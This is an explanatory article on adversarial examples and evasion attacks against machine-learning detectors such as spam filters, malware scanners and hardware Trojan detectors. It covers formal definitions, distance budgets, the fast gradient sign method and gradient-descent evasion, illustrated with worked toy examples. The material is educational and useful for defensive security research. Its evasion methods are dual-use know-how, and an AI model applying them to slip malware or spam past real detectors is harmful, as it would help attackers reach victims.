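# Adversarial perturbations and the evasion of machine-learning detectors

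## Detectors, scores and the attacker

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, made to a malicious input so that a machine-learning detector labels it benign. The input may be a program, an email or a circuit design, and it still does its intended harm after the change. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the attempt to get it past a trained detector an evasion attack. This is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks.

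A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A detector here means a classifier with two categories, malicious and benign. Antivirus companies also use signatures, which are patterns that match a known threat. In a learned detector, a training algorithm derives the pattern from examples instead of a person writing it. The result may be a short list of weights or several hundred decision trees.

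### From samples to a label

The builder of a detector collects samples and labels each one. Each sample then becomes a feature vector, a list of numbers of fixed length and order that represents the input. In a spam filter, the numbers might count how often certain words occur. The choice of features matters because the detector must give the same label to any two inputs with the same feature vector, however different they are otherwise.

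Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its outputs agree as closely as possible with the labels. The algorithm tries to minimize the loss function, which measures the disagreement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates this training stage from the deployment stage, in which the finished model predicts labels for new, unlabelled samples. The builder usually tests the model between the two stages on labelled samples not used in training.

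Most detectors label an input by computing a single number, the score. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) uses x for the feature vector and g(x) for the score. The detector labels the input malicious if g(x) is 0 or more and benign otherwise. The paper distinguishes this assigned label from the true label, y, because the two can differ.

The simplest score is a weighted sum, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, with one weight for each feature and a constant b. For example, a toy spam filter might count three words and learn weights of 3 for "prize", 2 for "free" and −2 for "meeting", with b = −4. An email with one "prize" and one "free" has the feature vector (1, 1, 0) and the score 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the filter labels it malicious. An email with one "free" and one "meeting" scores 2 − 2 − 4 = −4 and passes.

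Many detectors report a probability between 0 and 1 and use 0.5 as the threshold, which is often equivalent to using a threshold of 0 on the weighted sum. Logistic regression, for example, passes the weighted sum through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since σ(0) = 0.5 and σ is increasing, the probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the sum is at least 0. The first email above would get a probability of about 0.73.

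The gradient of a score lists, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, here (3, 2, −2), and it is the same at every input.

### A spam filter, a malware scanner and a Trojan detector

The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin works much like the toy filter, but it weighs rules, which can cover more than single words. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page of the project's documentation, the filter checks which rules apply to an email, adds up their scores and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5.0. Subtracting 5 from the total moves the threshold to 0. The weights also come from data. According to the comments in Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, they were generated by a perceptron, an early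 and simple algorithm for learning weighted sums. The input is an email, and the features record which words or rules match. The malicious function is what the sender needs the message to achieve, such as selling the reader something or getting them to click a link.

A static malware scanner reads a file without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a large dataset for building such scanners, together with trained example scanners. Most of its 3.2 million files are Windows programs. Each file becomes a vector of 2,568 numbers, which cover its size, the frequencies of its byte values, matches with 76 strings or string patterns, fields from the headers that tell Windows how to load the program, details of its digital signature, and 88 warnings and errors that a parser may raise while reading it. The model is a set of decision trees that the program LightGBM grew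 over 500 rounds, each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. The malicious function is what a program does once it runs, such as encrypting the victim's documents for ransom. The scanner never observes this, so it judges a file by how files that do such things tend to look.

People cannot examine millions of files one by one, so Joyce and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five products with no known business relationship flagged it, and as benign if none did on a new scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded the ambiguous files in between, which presumably included some of the hardest to classify. The "true" labels in this dataset therefore come from the combined results of other detectors.

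Static scanners can also be much simpler. Biggio and colleagues worked with a PDF scanner whose features are the counts of about 100 different keywords that mark embedded objects.

The third detector looks for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip design. Chip designers buy ready-made blocks from outside vendors, and a dishonest vendor can hide a Trojan in one. *R-HTDetector* (Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues, 2022) describes the two parts of a typical Trojan: a trigger, which monitors signals inside the chip until some condition holds, and a payload, which then does damage such as leaking information, slowing the chip down or stopping it. The attacker picks a trigger condition that ordinary testing is unlikely to produce, so designers want a way to find Trojans without setting them off.

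The detector's input is a gate-level netlist, which describes the design as logic gates and the wires, or nets, that connect them. The detector labels each net separately, so one design yields many feature vectors. Hasegawa and colleagues list 51 features per net, including the number of gate inputs up to five levels away, the number of flip-flops (one-bit memory elements) nearby, and the shortest distance to the circuit's external inputs and outputs. A neural network turns these features into a probability that the net belongs to a Trojan. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses only five structural features, chosen partly because hardware engineers can readily understand and act on them.

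### Two kinds of error, and the price of moving the threshold

A false positive, or false alarm, is a benign input that the detector labels malicious. A false negative is a malicious input that it labels benign. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. A scanner that flags 90 out of 100 malicious files has a true positive rate of 90% and ten false negatives.

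An evader wants a false negative. Someone who wants a program to run on a stranger's computer, or a Trojan to reach the factory, needs the sample to get past the detector and gains nothing from a false alarm. (Flooding a filter with false alarms until its owner switches it off is a different aim.) In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues describe the opponent in spam, fraud and intrusion detection as someone who manipulates the data so that the classifier produces false negatives.

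The obvious reply is to make the detector stricter. For the toy filter that means raising the constant b, which lifts every score by the same amount and so has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose ten emails arrive, five of them spam:

| Constant b | Scores of the spam | Scores of the legitimate email | Spam caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4, 2, 1, −1, −3 | −1, −2, −4, −6, −7 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
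| −1 | 7, 5, 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −3, −4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The stricter filter catches all the spam but also discards two legitimate emails. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, any threshold will misclassify some emails, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Only better features or better training can change that order. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the full range of choices by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.

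The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* recommends a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than false negatives, because most people find losing a legitimate message far worse than receiving spam. The SpamAssassin project therefore set its weights to give roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at the default threshold.

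Joyce and colleagues report that their LightGBM malware scanner has a true positive rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. On their test set of 303,000 benign files and as many malicious ones, that means about 3,030 false alarms and some 16,700 missed files. An ordinary computer holds far more harmless files than harmful ones, and users would soon abandon a scanner that raised false alarms at this rate, which is 10,000 for every million harmless files. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware-detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. This limit gives attackers room to evade detection, since a defender who could tolerate any number of false alarms could flag every file.

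It also explains why researchers tend to fix the false positive rate first, at 1% for Joyce and colleagues and at 0.5% in the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, and then measure how much malware gets through. Accuracy, the share of all inputs labelled correctly, would be a poor guide. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a collection of Trojan-infected circuits gate by gate, and only 340 of the 49,124 gates belong to a Trojan. A program that called every gate benign would be right 99.3% of the time without finding a single Trojan gate.

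### Will the future look like the training data?

All these rates come from tests on samples that the builder already has. Expecting the same rates in deployment assumes that the training samples, test samples and future inputs are all drawn from one stationary probability distribution, meaning one that does not change. Biggio and colleagues point out that classical machine learning makes this assumption and that security applications do not fit it.

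The assumption can fail even without an attacker. Xiao and colleagues tested a Trojan detector with the same 36 features per gate and the same threshold, changing only how they divided the gates into training and test sets. Their circuits came from Trust-Hub, a public benchmark collection with several versions of the same host circuit, each containing a different Trojan. When they pooled all the gates and split them at random, a random forest (a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees) caught 85.4% of the Trojan gates, with a false positive rate of 0.06%. When they kept every version of the tested host circuit out of the training set, it caught 39.1%, and the false positive rate rose to 0.31%.

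The drop occurred because the random split had tested the detector largely on circuitry that was already in its training data. In the host families with more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 benign gates share a name with a gate in a sibling version. Lowering the threshold would not have restored performance, because many Trojan gates now ranked below benign ones. Performance fell in all of Xiao and colleagues' five host families, but five is a small sample and the results differ widely between them, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other circuits.

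Malware changes too, although Joyce and colleagues found that a few months made little difference. They trained the scanner on files from 52 consecutive weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. It scored 0.997 out of 1 on a measure that summarises precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) against the true positive rate over all thresholds. The score was 0.899 for malware from 75 families absent from the training data, and 0.572 for 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had at first missed.

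Part of that fall is an artefact of the small size of both special groups, since the measure drops whenever malicious files are few compared with benign ones. But the group from new families is even smaller and did much better, so rarity alone cannot explain the 0.572, and the missed files are also harder to detect. The experiment cannot show whether their makers altered them with any machine-learning detector in mind.

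An attacker who chooses the inputs undermines the assumption more than time or an unfamiliar circuit does. Dalvi and colleagues write that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the process that generates the data is independent of what the data miner does. Here the attacker adapts the inputs to the detector, so the detector's performance can fall quickly after deployment. Training gives little protection because it corrects errors only on the samples it has. Biggio and colleagues observe that training barely constrains the score in parts of the feature space where samples are scarce or absent. Ordinary inputs seldom fall in those regions, so ordinary tests hardly reveal the problem, but an attacker can search there deliberately.

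A larger test set of the same kind would only give a more precise average over inputs that nobody chose for their effect on the detector. The 94.48% true positive rate that Joyce and colleagues report is such an average, taken over the malware that happened to reach VirusTotal between late September and mid-December 2024. An attacker who finds or makes one file like the 5.52% that the scanner missed can send it to a thousand people, and the true positive rate for those thousand deliveries is zero.

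## What an adversarial example is

A detector can miss a malicious file without anyone having tried to fool it. An adversarial example is an error that someone causes on purpose, starting from an input that the detector gets right. Write x for the feature vector of the original, y for its true label and f(x) for the label that the detector assigns. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and obtains x′ = x + δ. The altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it meets four conditions:

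1. The detector labels the original correctly: f(x) = y.
2. The altered input still has the true label y.
3. The detector labels the altered input wrongly: f(x′) ≠ y.
4. The change satisfies a stated constraint. Usually this is d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest permitted distance from the original.

For a malicious original, this means g(x) is 0 or more and g(x′) is below 0, while the program, email or circuit that x′ represents can still do harm.

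The definition requires the original to be labeled correctly, which ensures that the perturbation caused the error. It also limits the change, because otherwise every malicious file the detector missed would count as an altered version of every one it detected.

The true label is the hardest part to check. Someone has to run the program to see whether it still encrypts documents, because the feature vector doesn't show this. Research on images usually avoids this work by relying on the distance constraint. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial example", notes that an imperceptibly small change does not normally turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. A small enough budget therefore preserves the true label of an image. It doesn't guarantee this for software, because changing a single byte can stop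 a program from working.

Sources differ on whether the change must be small. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers at the antivirus company McAfee, defines an adversarial example as a "slightly modified" input. Vassilev and colleagues write that in evasion the attacker changes the classification "often with only minimal perturbation", so the change need not be small. Their glossary doesn't mention size and defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model.

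The glossary entry also doesn't mention the original's label or the true label, but its wording implies a condition on each. The original must have been classified correctly, because a change can only "induce" an error that was not there before. The true label must stay the same, because a file that has become harmless is not misclassified when the detector calls it benign. The real difference between the definitions is how large the change can be. A spam message with 500 extra words is an adversarial example under the glossary definition and probably not under the stricter one. The looser definition suits detectors better, because someone sending malware needs the program to keep working but has little reason to keep the change small when victims never look at the bytes.

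### From spam filters to image classifiers

Researchers studied such inputs for almost a decade before they were called adversarial examples. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for every change to a message. Their filter used naive Bayes, which assigns a number to each feature and adds these numbers up. Each number is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the feature's value occurs in spam to how often it occurs in legitimate mail. The adversary tries to push the sum below the filter's threshold with the smallest total penalty.

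Suppose the total exceeds the threshold by 3, and the spammer has three possible edits. Two have a cost of 1 each and lower the total by 2 and by 1.5, while a more drastic edit has a cost of 3 and lowers it by 3.5. The first two together also lower the total by 3.5, but at a cost of 2, so the spammer chooses them. Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum cost camouflage, meaning the altered message that gets past the filter at the lowest cost. Finding it exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best combination of items, but they give a fast method that comes as close as desired. The adversary uses the camouflage only if its cost is less than the value of getting through, so a spammer will not edit a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

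Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the attacker learn about the filter by sending it test messages. They start from a base message, the one that makes the best sales pitch, and measure the cost of a variant x as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢᵃ is the base message's value for feature i and aᵢ is the price of changing that feature. Removing the product's name would have a high price and removing most other words a lower one. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among all messages that the filter labels legitimate.

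Lowd and Meek then counted the changes needed to evade two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, where each word added or disguised counted as one change. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the attacker needed a median of 23 changes to get past a naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a maximum-entropy filter. The worst cases took 723 and 49 changes, respectively. Both filters were strict enough to flag 10% of legitimate mail. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker's search never got started, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

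According to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently found a way in 2013 to use the gradient to compute such changes for neural networks as well as linear models. Biggio and colleagues were working on security and tested their attack on the PDF scanner. Szegedy and colleagues were studying image recognition. They expected a network that recognises objects well to be stable under tiny changes to a picture, but for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they could produce a nearly indistinguishable image that the network got wrong. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1.

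### Two ways to write the problem

These papers use two standard formulations. One asks for the smallest change that flips the label:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y.

Minimum cost camouflage and minimal adversarial cost both describe the smallest change that evades a classifier, measured by the attacker's cost instead of by distance. For images, Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest r such that f(x + r) = l, where l is a label chosen in advance and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they use an approximation.

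The other formulation fixes the budget and asks for the lowest score within it:

minimize g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

Biggio and colleagues prefer this one because an attacker who stops as soon as the label flips ends up with a score just below 0, and a defender can catch that sample by adjusting the threshold slightly. A sample with a very low score still evades detection after that adjustment. Biggio and colleagues also allow further constraints that suit the application, such as requiring that some features only increase.

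The two formulations give the same result on whether an attack is possible within a given budget, because the smallest change that flips the label fits the budget exactly when the lowest score within the budget is negative. One measures the distance from an input to the nearest error, and the other measures how badly wrong the detector can be within a fixed distance.

Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, such as the one that caused images to be labeled "ostrich", the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while in an untargeted attack the attacker accepts any wrong label. The distinction matters for a classifier that sorts malware into families, but not for a detector with two labels, where the only wrong label for a malicious file is "benign".

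### How large is a change?

Both formulations need a distance. Three are common, and each takes the perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) and returns one number:

- L0 is the number of features that change at all.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature.

Biggio and colleagues write that the choice of distance measure depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. For spam, they suggest limiting the number of altered words, which is an L0 budget. For images, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies L∞ by the precision of the data. An image that stores each pixel in 8 bits cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that at every pixel. File features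 have no such natural unit. A scanner's feature vector may contain a file size in bytes and frequencies between 0 and 1, so a plain L2 distance would mostly measure the change in file size. Researchers have to rescale the features first, and the rescaling partly determines which changes count as small.

A hypothetical detector shows how much the choice matters. It computes a weighted sum of 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. A malicious file scores 0.9, so the detector catches it. The attacker then changes every feature by 0.02, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change reduces the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes reduce it by 1.0, to −0.1, and the detector labels the file benign.

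The attacker could achieve the same reduction by moving fewer features further:

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature by 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| 20 features by 1 | 20 | 4.47 | 1 | −0.1 |
| One feature by 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | −0.1 |

The perturbation in the top row is tiny by L∞ and as large as possible by L0, and the bottom row reverses this. Under the cost function of Lowd and Meek, with a coefficient of 1 per unit of change, all three perturbations have a value of exactly 20. If the weights were unequal, changing only the feature with the most weight relative to its coefficient would always minimize that function. Under an L∞ limit, the best strategy is instead to change every feature a little. A claim that a detector resists "small" perturbations is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the distance measure.

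The same file illustrates the two formulations. Measured by L∞, the smallest change that flips the label is just over 0.018 per feature, because a change of exactly 0.018 lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.018 = 0.9, to 0, which still counts as malicious. The lowest score within a budget of 0.02 is −0.1. A defender who raised the constant b by 0.05 would catch a sample that scored −0.001 but would still miss one that scored −0.1.

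### Why tiny changes add up

None of the 1,000 moves would matter alone. They work because they all push the score in the same direction. If each feature instead moved up or down by 0.02 at random, with equal probability and independently of the others, each move would shift the score by 0.001 and most of the shifts would cancel out. Their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. To bring the score below 0, more than 950 of the 1,000 moves would have to lower it, which is as unlikely as getting more than 950 heads in 1,000 coin tosses and for practical purposes never happens.

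Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule for a linear model with n features whose weights have average size m. Moving every feature by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n, so the shift grows in proportion to the number of features while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. With 10 features instead of 1,000, the attacker in the example could have lowered the score by only 0.01. When the weights are all of equal size, as they are here, random moves of the same size shift the score by only about ε × m × √n. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples seem strange partly because people live in three dimensions and have no intuition for how hundreds of small effects add up.

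The rule depends on the average weight not shrinking as the number of features grows. If it shrank in proportion, m × n would stay constant and extra features would not help the attacker. In the example, the attacker can also change every feature freely, which the maker of a real file or circuit usually cannot do.

### The fast gradient sign method

Neural networks do not compute a weighted sum of their inputs, but close to any given input most of them behave roughly as if they did. For a small perturbation δ,

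g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

where ∇g(x), the gradient, takes the place of the list of weights. The best perturbation within an L∞ budget then follows the recipe from the linear example: move every feature by ε against the sign of its entry in the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method and write it with the loss function, J:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the trained model, which stay fixed. Increasing the loss on a malicious input lowers its score. The method needs one gradient and takes one step, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a computationally intensive optimization for every image. Later attacks mostly repeat the step many times.

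For a linear model, the gradient-sign method finds the most harmful perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they altered the images by one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25. For neural networks the method only approximates the most harmful perturbation, but a maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, still misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

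A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, so these perturbations are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this budget is reasonable because each pixel in this dataset essentially records ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. On a colour photograph, they fooled the network GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

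A maxout network trained on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the gradient-sign examples. Training a somewhat larger network on gradient-sign examples themselves, a defence called adversarial training, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on noise was less effective because, as in the linear example, random noise hardly moves the score, so the noisy images are scarcely harder to classify than the originals.

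### Why do such examples exist?

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in small, improbable "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image rarely finds. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build them from linear or nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, but the effects of many small input changes then add up, as they do in a weighted sum.

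Several of their results support this. Linear classifiers are just as easy to fool, so nonlinearity is not necessary for the effect. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the wrong labels filled a continuous stretch of the path, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. Averaging twelve separately trained networks hardly helped, since the combined model still misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against it. Networks built from radial basis functions, which respond strongly only near particular points, made errors on 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%.

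*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but proposed another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's central premise, that a network is linear in the region around an input. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper found many of these pieces between an image and its adversarial version. It also found that gradient-sign directions crossed significantly more pieces than random directions did, and concluded that the premise is false.

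This rules out one constant slope between the original and the altered image, but small effects can still accumulate, since the score can keep moving in the same direction while its slope changes. A single gradient-sign step would be unlikely to succeed so often if the slopes of neighbouring pieces were unrelated. How far the linear explanation applies also depends on the detector. It holds exactly for a filter that computes a weighted sum. It explains much less about the tree-based malware scanner that Joyce and colleagues trained, because a decision tree's score stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold and then jumps.

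Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. One explanation is that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. A "feature" here can be any pattern in the input, including one spread thinly over many entries of the feature vector.

The detector with 1,000 features also illustrates this. Suppose malicious files score 0.9 on average and benign files −0.9, and every feature contributes equally to the difference. The two classes then differ by an average of only 0.036 on each feature. Suppose each feature also varies independently among files of the same class, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A detector that used just one feature would be right about 54% of the time, while one that used all 1,000 would be right about 99.8%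 of the time. But if an attacker shifts every feature by 0.02, a tenth of its standard deviation, in the direction that lowers the score, the average malicious file drops to −0.1 and the full detector catches only about 38% of the malware.

This detector was trained correctly. Every pattern it uses helps distinguish the classes, and a detector that ignored these patterns would do worse on ordinary files. On this account, the attacker fools the model by changing evidence that is genuine but easy to alter. A feature would be robust if the classes differed on it by far more than the attacker could change it.

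Researchers disagree about how much of the phenomenon this explains. Vassilev and colleagues list it only as a possible explanation and limit it to computer vision, where they describe the fragile features as "not aligned with human perception". That phrase has no obvious meaning for a malware scanner, because people do not perceive a vector of 2,568 numbers. The nearest equivalent would be features that do not depend on what the program does. Biggio and colleagues observe that training barely constrains the score where samples are scarce, which suggests a competing explanation. In such a region the model may have learned no pattern, and its label would depend only on how the score happens to extend beyond the data.

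Transferability, the tendency of an example built for one model to fool another, gives some evidence on this. A perturbation that reverses real patterns should also fool other models that learned those patterns, while one that exploits an accident of a single model should usually fool only that model. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits for a network with two layers of 100 units and tried them on a similar network with 200 units per layer. The digits fooled the larger network 6.6% of the time, and digits made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise with a greater average distortion fooled neither. The examples therefore transferred far more often than chance would allow, but most failed on the other network. The test was severe, because each perturbation was barely larger than it needed to be to fool its own network.

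The linear explanation also predicts transfer, so transfer does not show which explanation is right. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

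Accuracy on ordinary inputs provides another test. If fragile features carry useful information, a model that learns to do without them should become less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually does reduce accuracy. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, however, it lowered the error rate on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Perhaps digits are simple enough that the robust features suffice. The evidence is consistent with some adversarial examples exploiting real patterns and others exploiting the quirks of a particular model. The proportions may well differ between images and malware.

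### Hard cases

An input that the detector already misses is not an adversarial example, because the attacker doesn't need to change it. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary leaves a message unchanged if the detector already misses it. This exclusion matters when researchers report success rates. Suppose a scanner misses 55 of 1,000 malicious files before any attack, and an attack then gets 500 of the other 945 through. Reporting 555 successes out of 1,000 would count the scanner's existing misses as successes of the attack. The attack's success rate is 500 out of 945, or 53%.

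Random noise usually doesn't produce an adversarial example because it doesn't change the classifier's output. Huang and colleagues tested a malware detector whose 491 features record which operating-system functions a program calls. Adding 12 features chosen with the help of the gradient cut the detection rate to 9.9%, while adding features at random did not lower it. Stronger noise can cause errors but may also leave the input without a clear true label. When Szegedy and colleagues distorted digits with noise as large as the whole pixel range, the digits became hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. An accidental change, such as a corrupted download, might occasionally change a detector's output and leave the program working, but this would be an ordinary error because nobody altered the file on purpose. If an attacker tries thousands of random changes and keeps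 one that succeeds, the result is an adversarial example because the attacker chose that change deliberately.

An edit that removes the malicious function changes the true label. If someone deletes the code that encrypts the victim's documents and nothing else in the program does harm, a scanner that labels the file benign is correct. An attack that works only on feature vectors can produce many of these false successes, because the score falls whether or not the program still functions. An edit can also remove only part of the function. A spam message with half its sales pitch removed may still earn the sender something, which a yes-or-no label cannot express. The cost functions of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek do express it, because they count every loss of effectiveness against the attacker.

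Someone might also alter a benign file to raise a false alarm, for example to make a scanner block a competitor's program. In the linear example, a benign file with a score of −0.9 would reach 0.1 if every feature moved by 0.02 in the direction of its weight. The altered file meets all four conditions with the labels exchanged, so it is an adversarial example even though it does not evade detection. The wording of Vassilev and colleagues also covers this case. Dalvi and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the adversary cannot modify innocent messages.

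Whether a large change that fools the detector counts as an adversarial example depends on the stated constraint. The spam message that needed 723 word changes would exceed a budget of 50, but it qualifies if the constraint is that the message must still make its pitch, which is what matters to the spammer. Researchers using the 50-word budget would count that message as a success for the filter, even though it would reach the recipient's inbox.

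A change can also be so large that no original is left. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on digits, and in 98.35% of cases it assigned a probability above one half to some digit. They distinguish these "rubbish class" inputs from adversarial examples because noise has no original and its true label is none of the ten digits. Malware written from scratch has a true label, but it has no original either. If a scanner misses it, the result is a false negative but not an adversarial example, even if the author wrote every line to evade that scanner.

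## The evasion setting: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

A result about evasion needs a description of the attacker. Someone who has a copy of the scanner and can change a hundred features of a file will get past it more often than someone who can change three and learns only whether the file got through. Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and Vassilev and colleagues use the same headings in their taxonomy.

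The attacker wants a malicious input that the detector labels benign, preferably with a score well below 0. The margin guards against a small shift of the threshold and, when the attacker can only estimate the score, against small errors in that estimate.

In an evasion attack, the attacker can change inputs after training but cannot alter the training data, labels or weights. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, note that poisoning gets less scrutiny than evasion because few people expect attackers to reach the training data. Attackers differ in how much they can change an input and which features they can change. Biggio and colleagues point out that most earlier work let the attacker change any feature freely and limited only the number or total cost of the changes. Real files often allow less freedom. Some counts can only go up,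 and some features change together, because adding one object to a document may raise several counts at once.

An attacker may know the training data, the choice of features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained weights, and the detector's outputs for inputs the attacker submits. A white-box attacker knows all of this and can compute the score and gradient of any input without querying the detector. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the features but not the weights.

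### Following the score downhill

Biggio and colleagues start from the fixed-budget problem given earlier, which is to find the lowest score within a distance d_max of the original. They replace the score g with ĝ, the attacker's estimate of it. ĝ equals g if the attacker has perfect knowledge; if the attacker's knowledge is limited, ĝ is the score of a surrogate model that the attacker trains to stand in for the detector.

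They solve the problem by gradient descent. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current point, takes a step of fixed length in the opposite direction, and repeats. If a step leaves the budget, the algorithm projects the point back to the nearest point the budget allows. It stops when another step would barely lower the score.

For example, a detector with two features might use the score g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. A malicious input at (2, 3) scores 8. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so a step of length 1 against it moves the input by (−0.6, −0.8) and lowers the score by 5. The first step reaches (1.4, 2.2), which scores 3. If the budget is an L2 distance of 2, the second step reaches (0.8, 1.4), which scores −2, and the detector labels the input benign. If the budget is 1.5, the second step exceeds it, and projection moves the point back to (1.1, 1.8), which scores 0.5 and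 is still malicious. Further steps end at the same point, so the attack fails. It would have needed a budget of just over 1.6.

If a model's score is a weighted sum, one long step works as well as several short ones. The scores of most other models curve, so the algorithm has to recompute the gradient after each step. Counts of words or keywords must be whole numbers, but a gradient step usually lands between them. Biggio and colleagues then pick the feasible neighbouring point whose change best matches the direction of the gradient.

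### Paths that lead nowhere

Gradient descent needs a slope, and there may be none far from the training data. One of the detectors in the experiments of Biggio and colleagues is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores an input by comparing it with stored training samples. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, its score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where yᵢ is 1 for a malicious sample and −1 for a benign one, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Each term fades quickly with distance. With γ = 1, a sample at a distance of 3 contributes only exp(−9), or about 0.0001, of its full weight. Far from all the stored samples, the score is practically equal to b and the gradient is practically 0. If b is positive, an input that ends up there is still labelled malicious, and no small change will help.

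A neural network's output can be nearly flat even at the starting point. The network in these experiments ends with the function σ, so its output g is a probability, and every entry of its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor falls from 0.25 when the network gives a file a 50% probability of being malicious to about 0.0001 when the probability is 99.99%, so the gradient becomes less useful to the attacker as the network becomes more confident.

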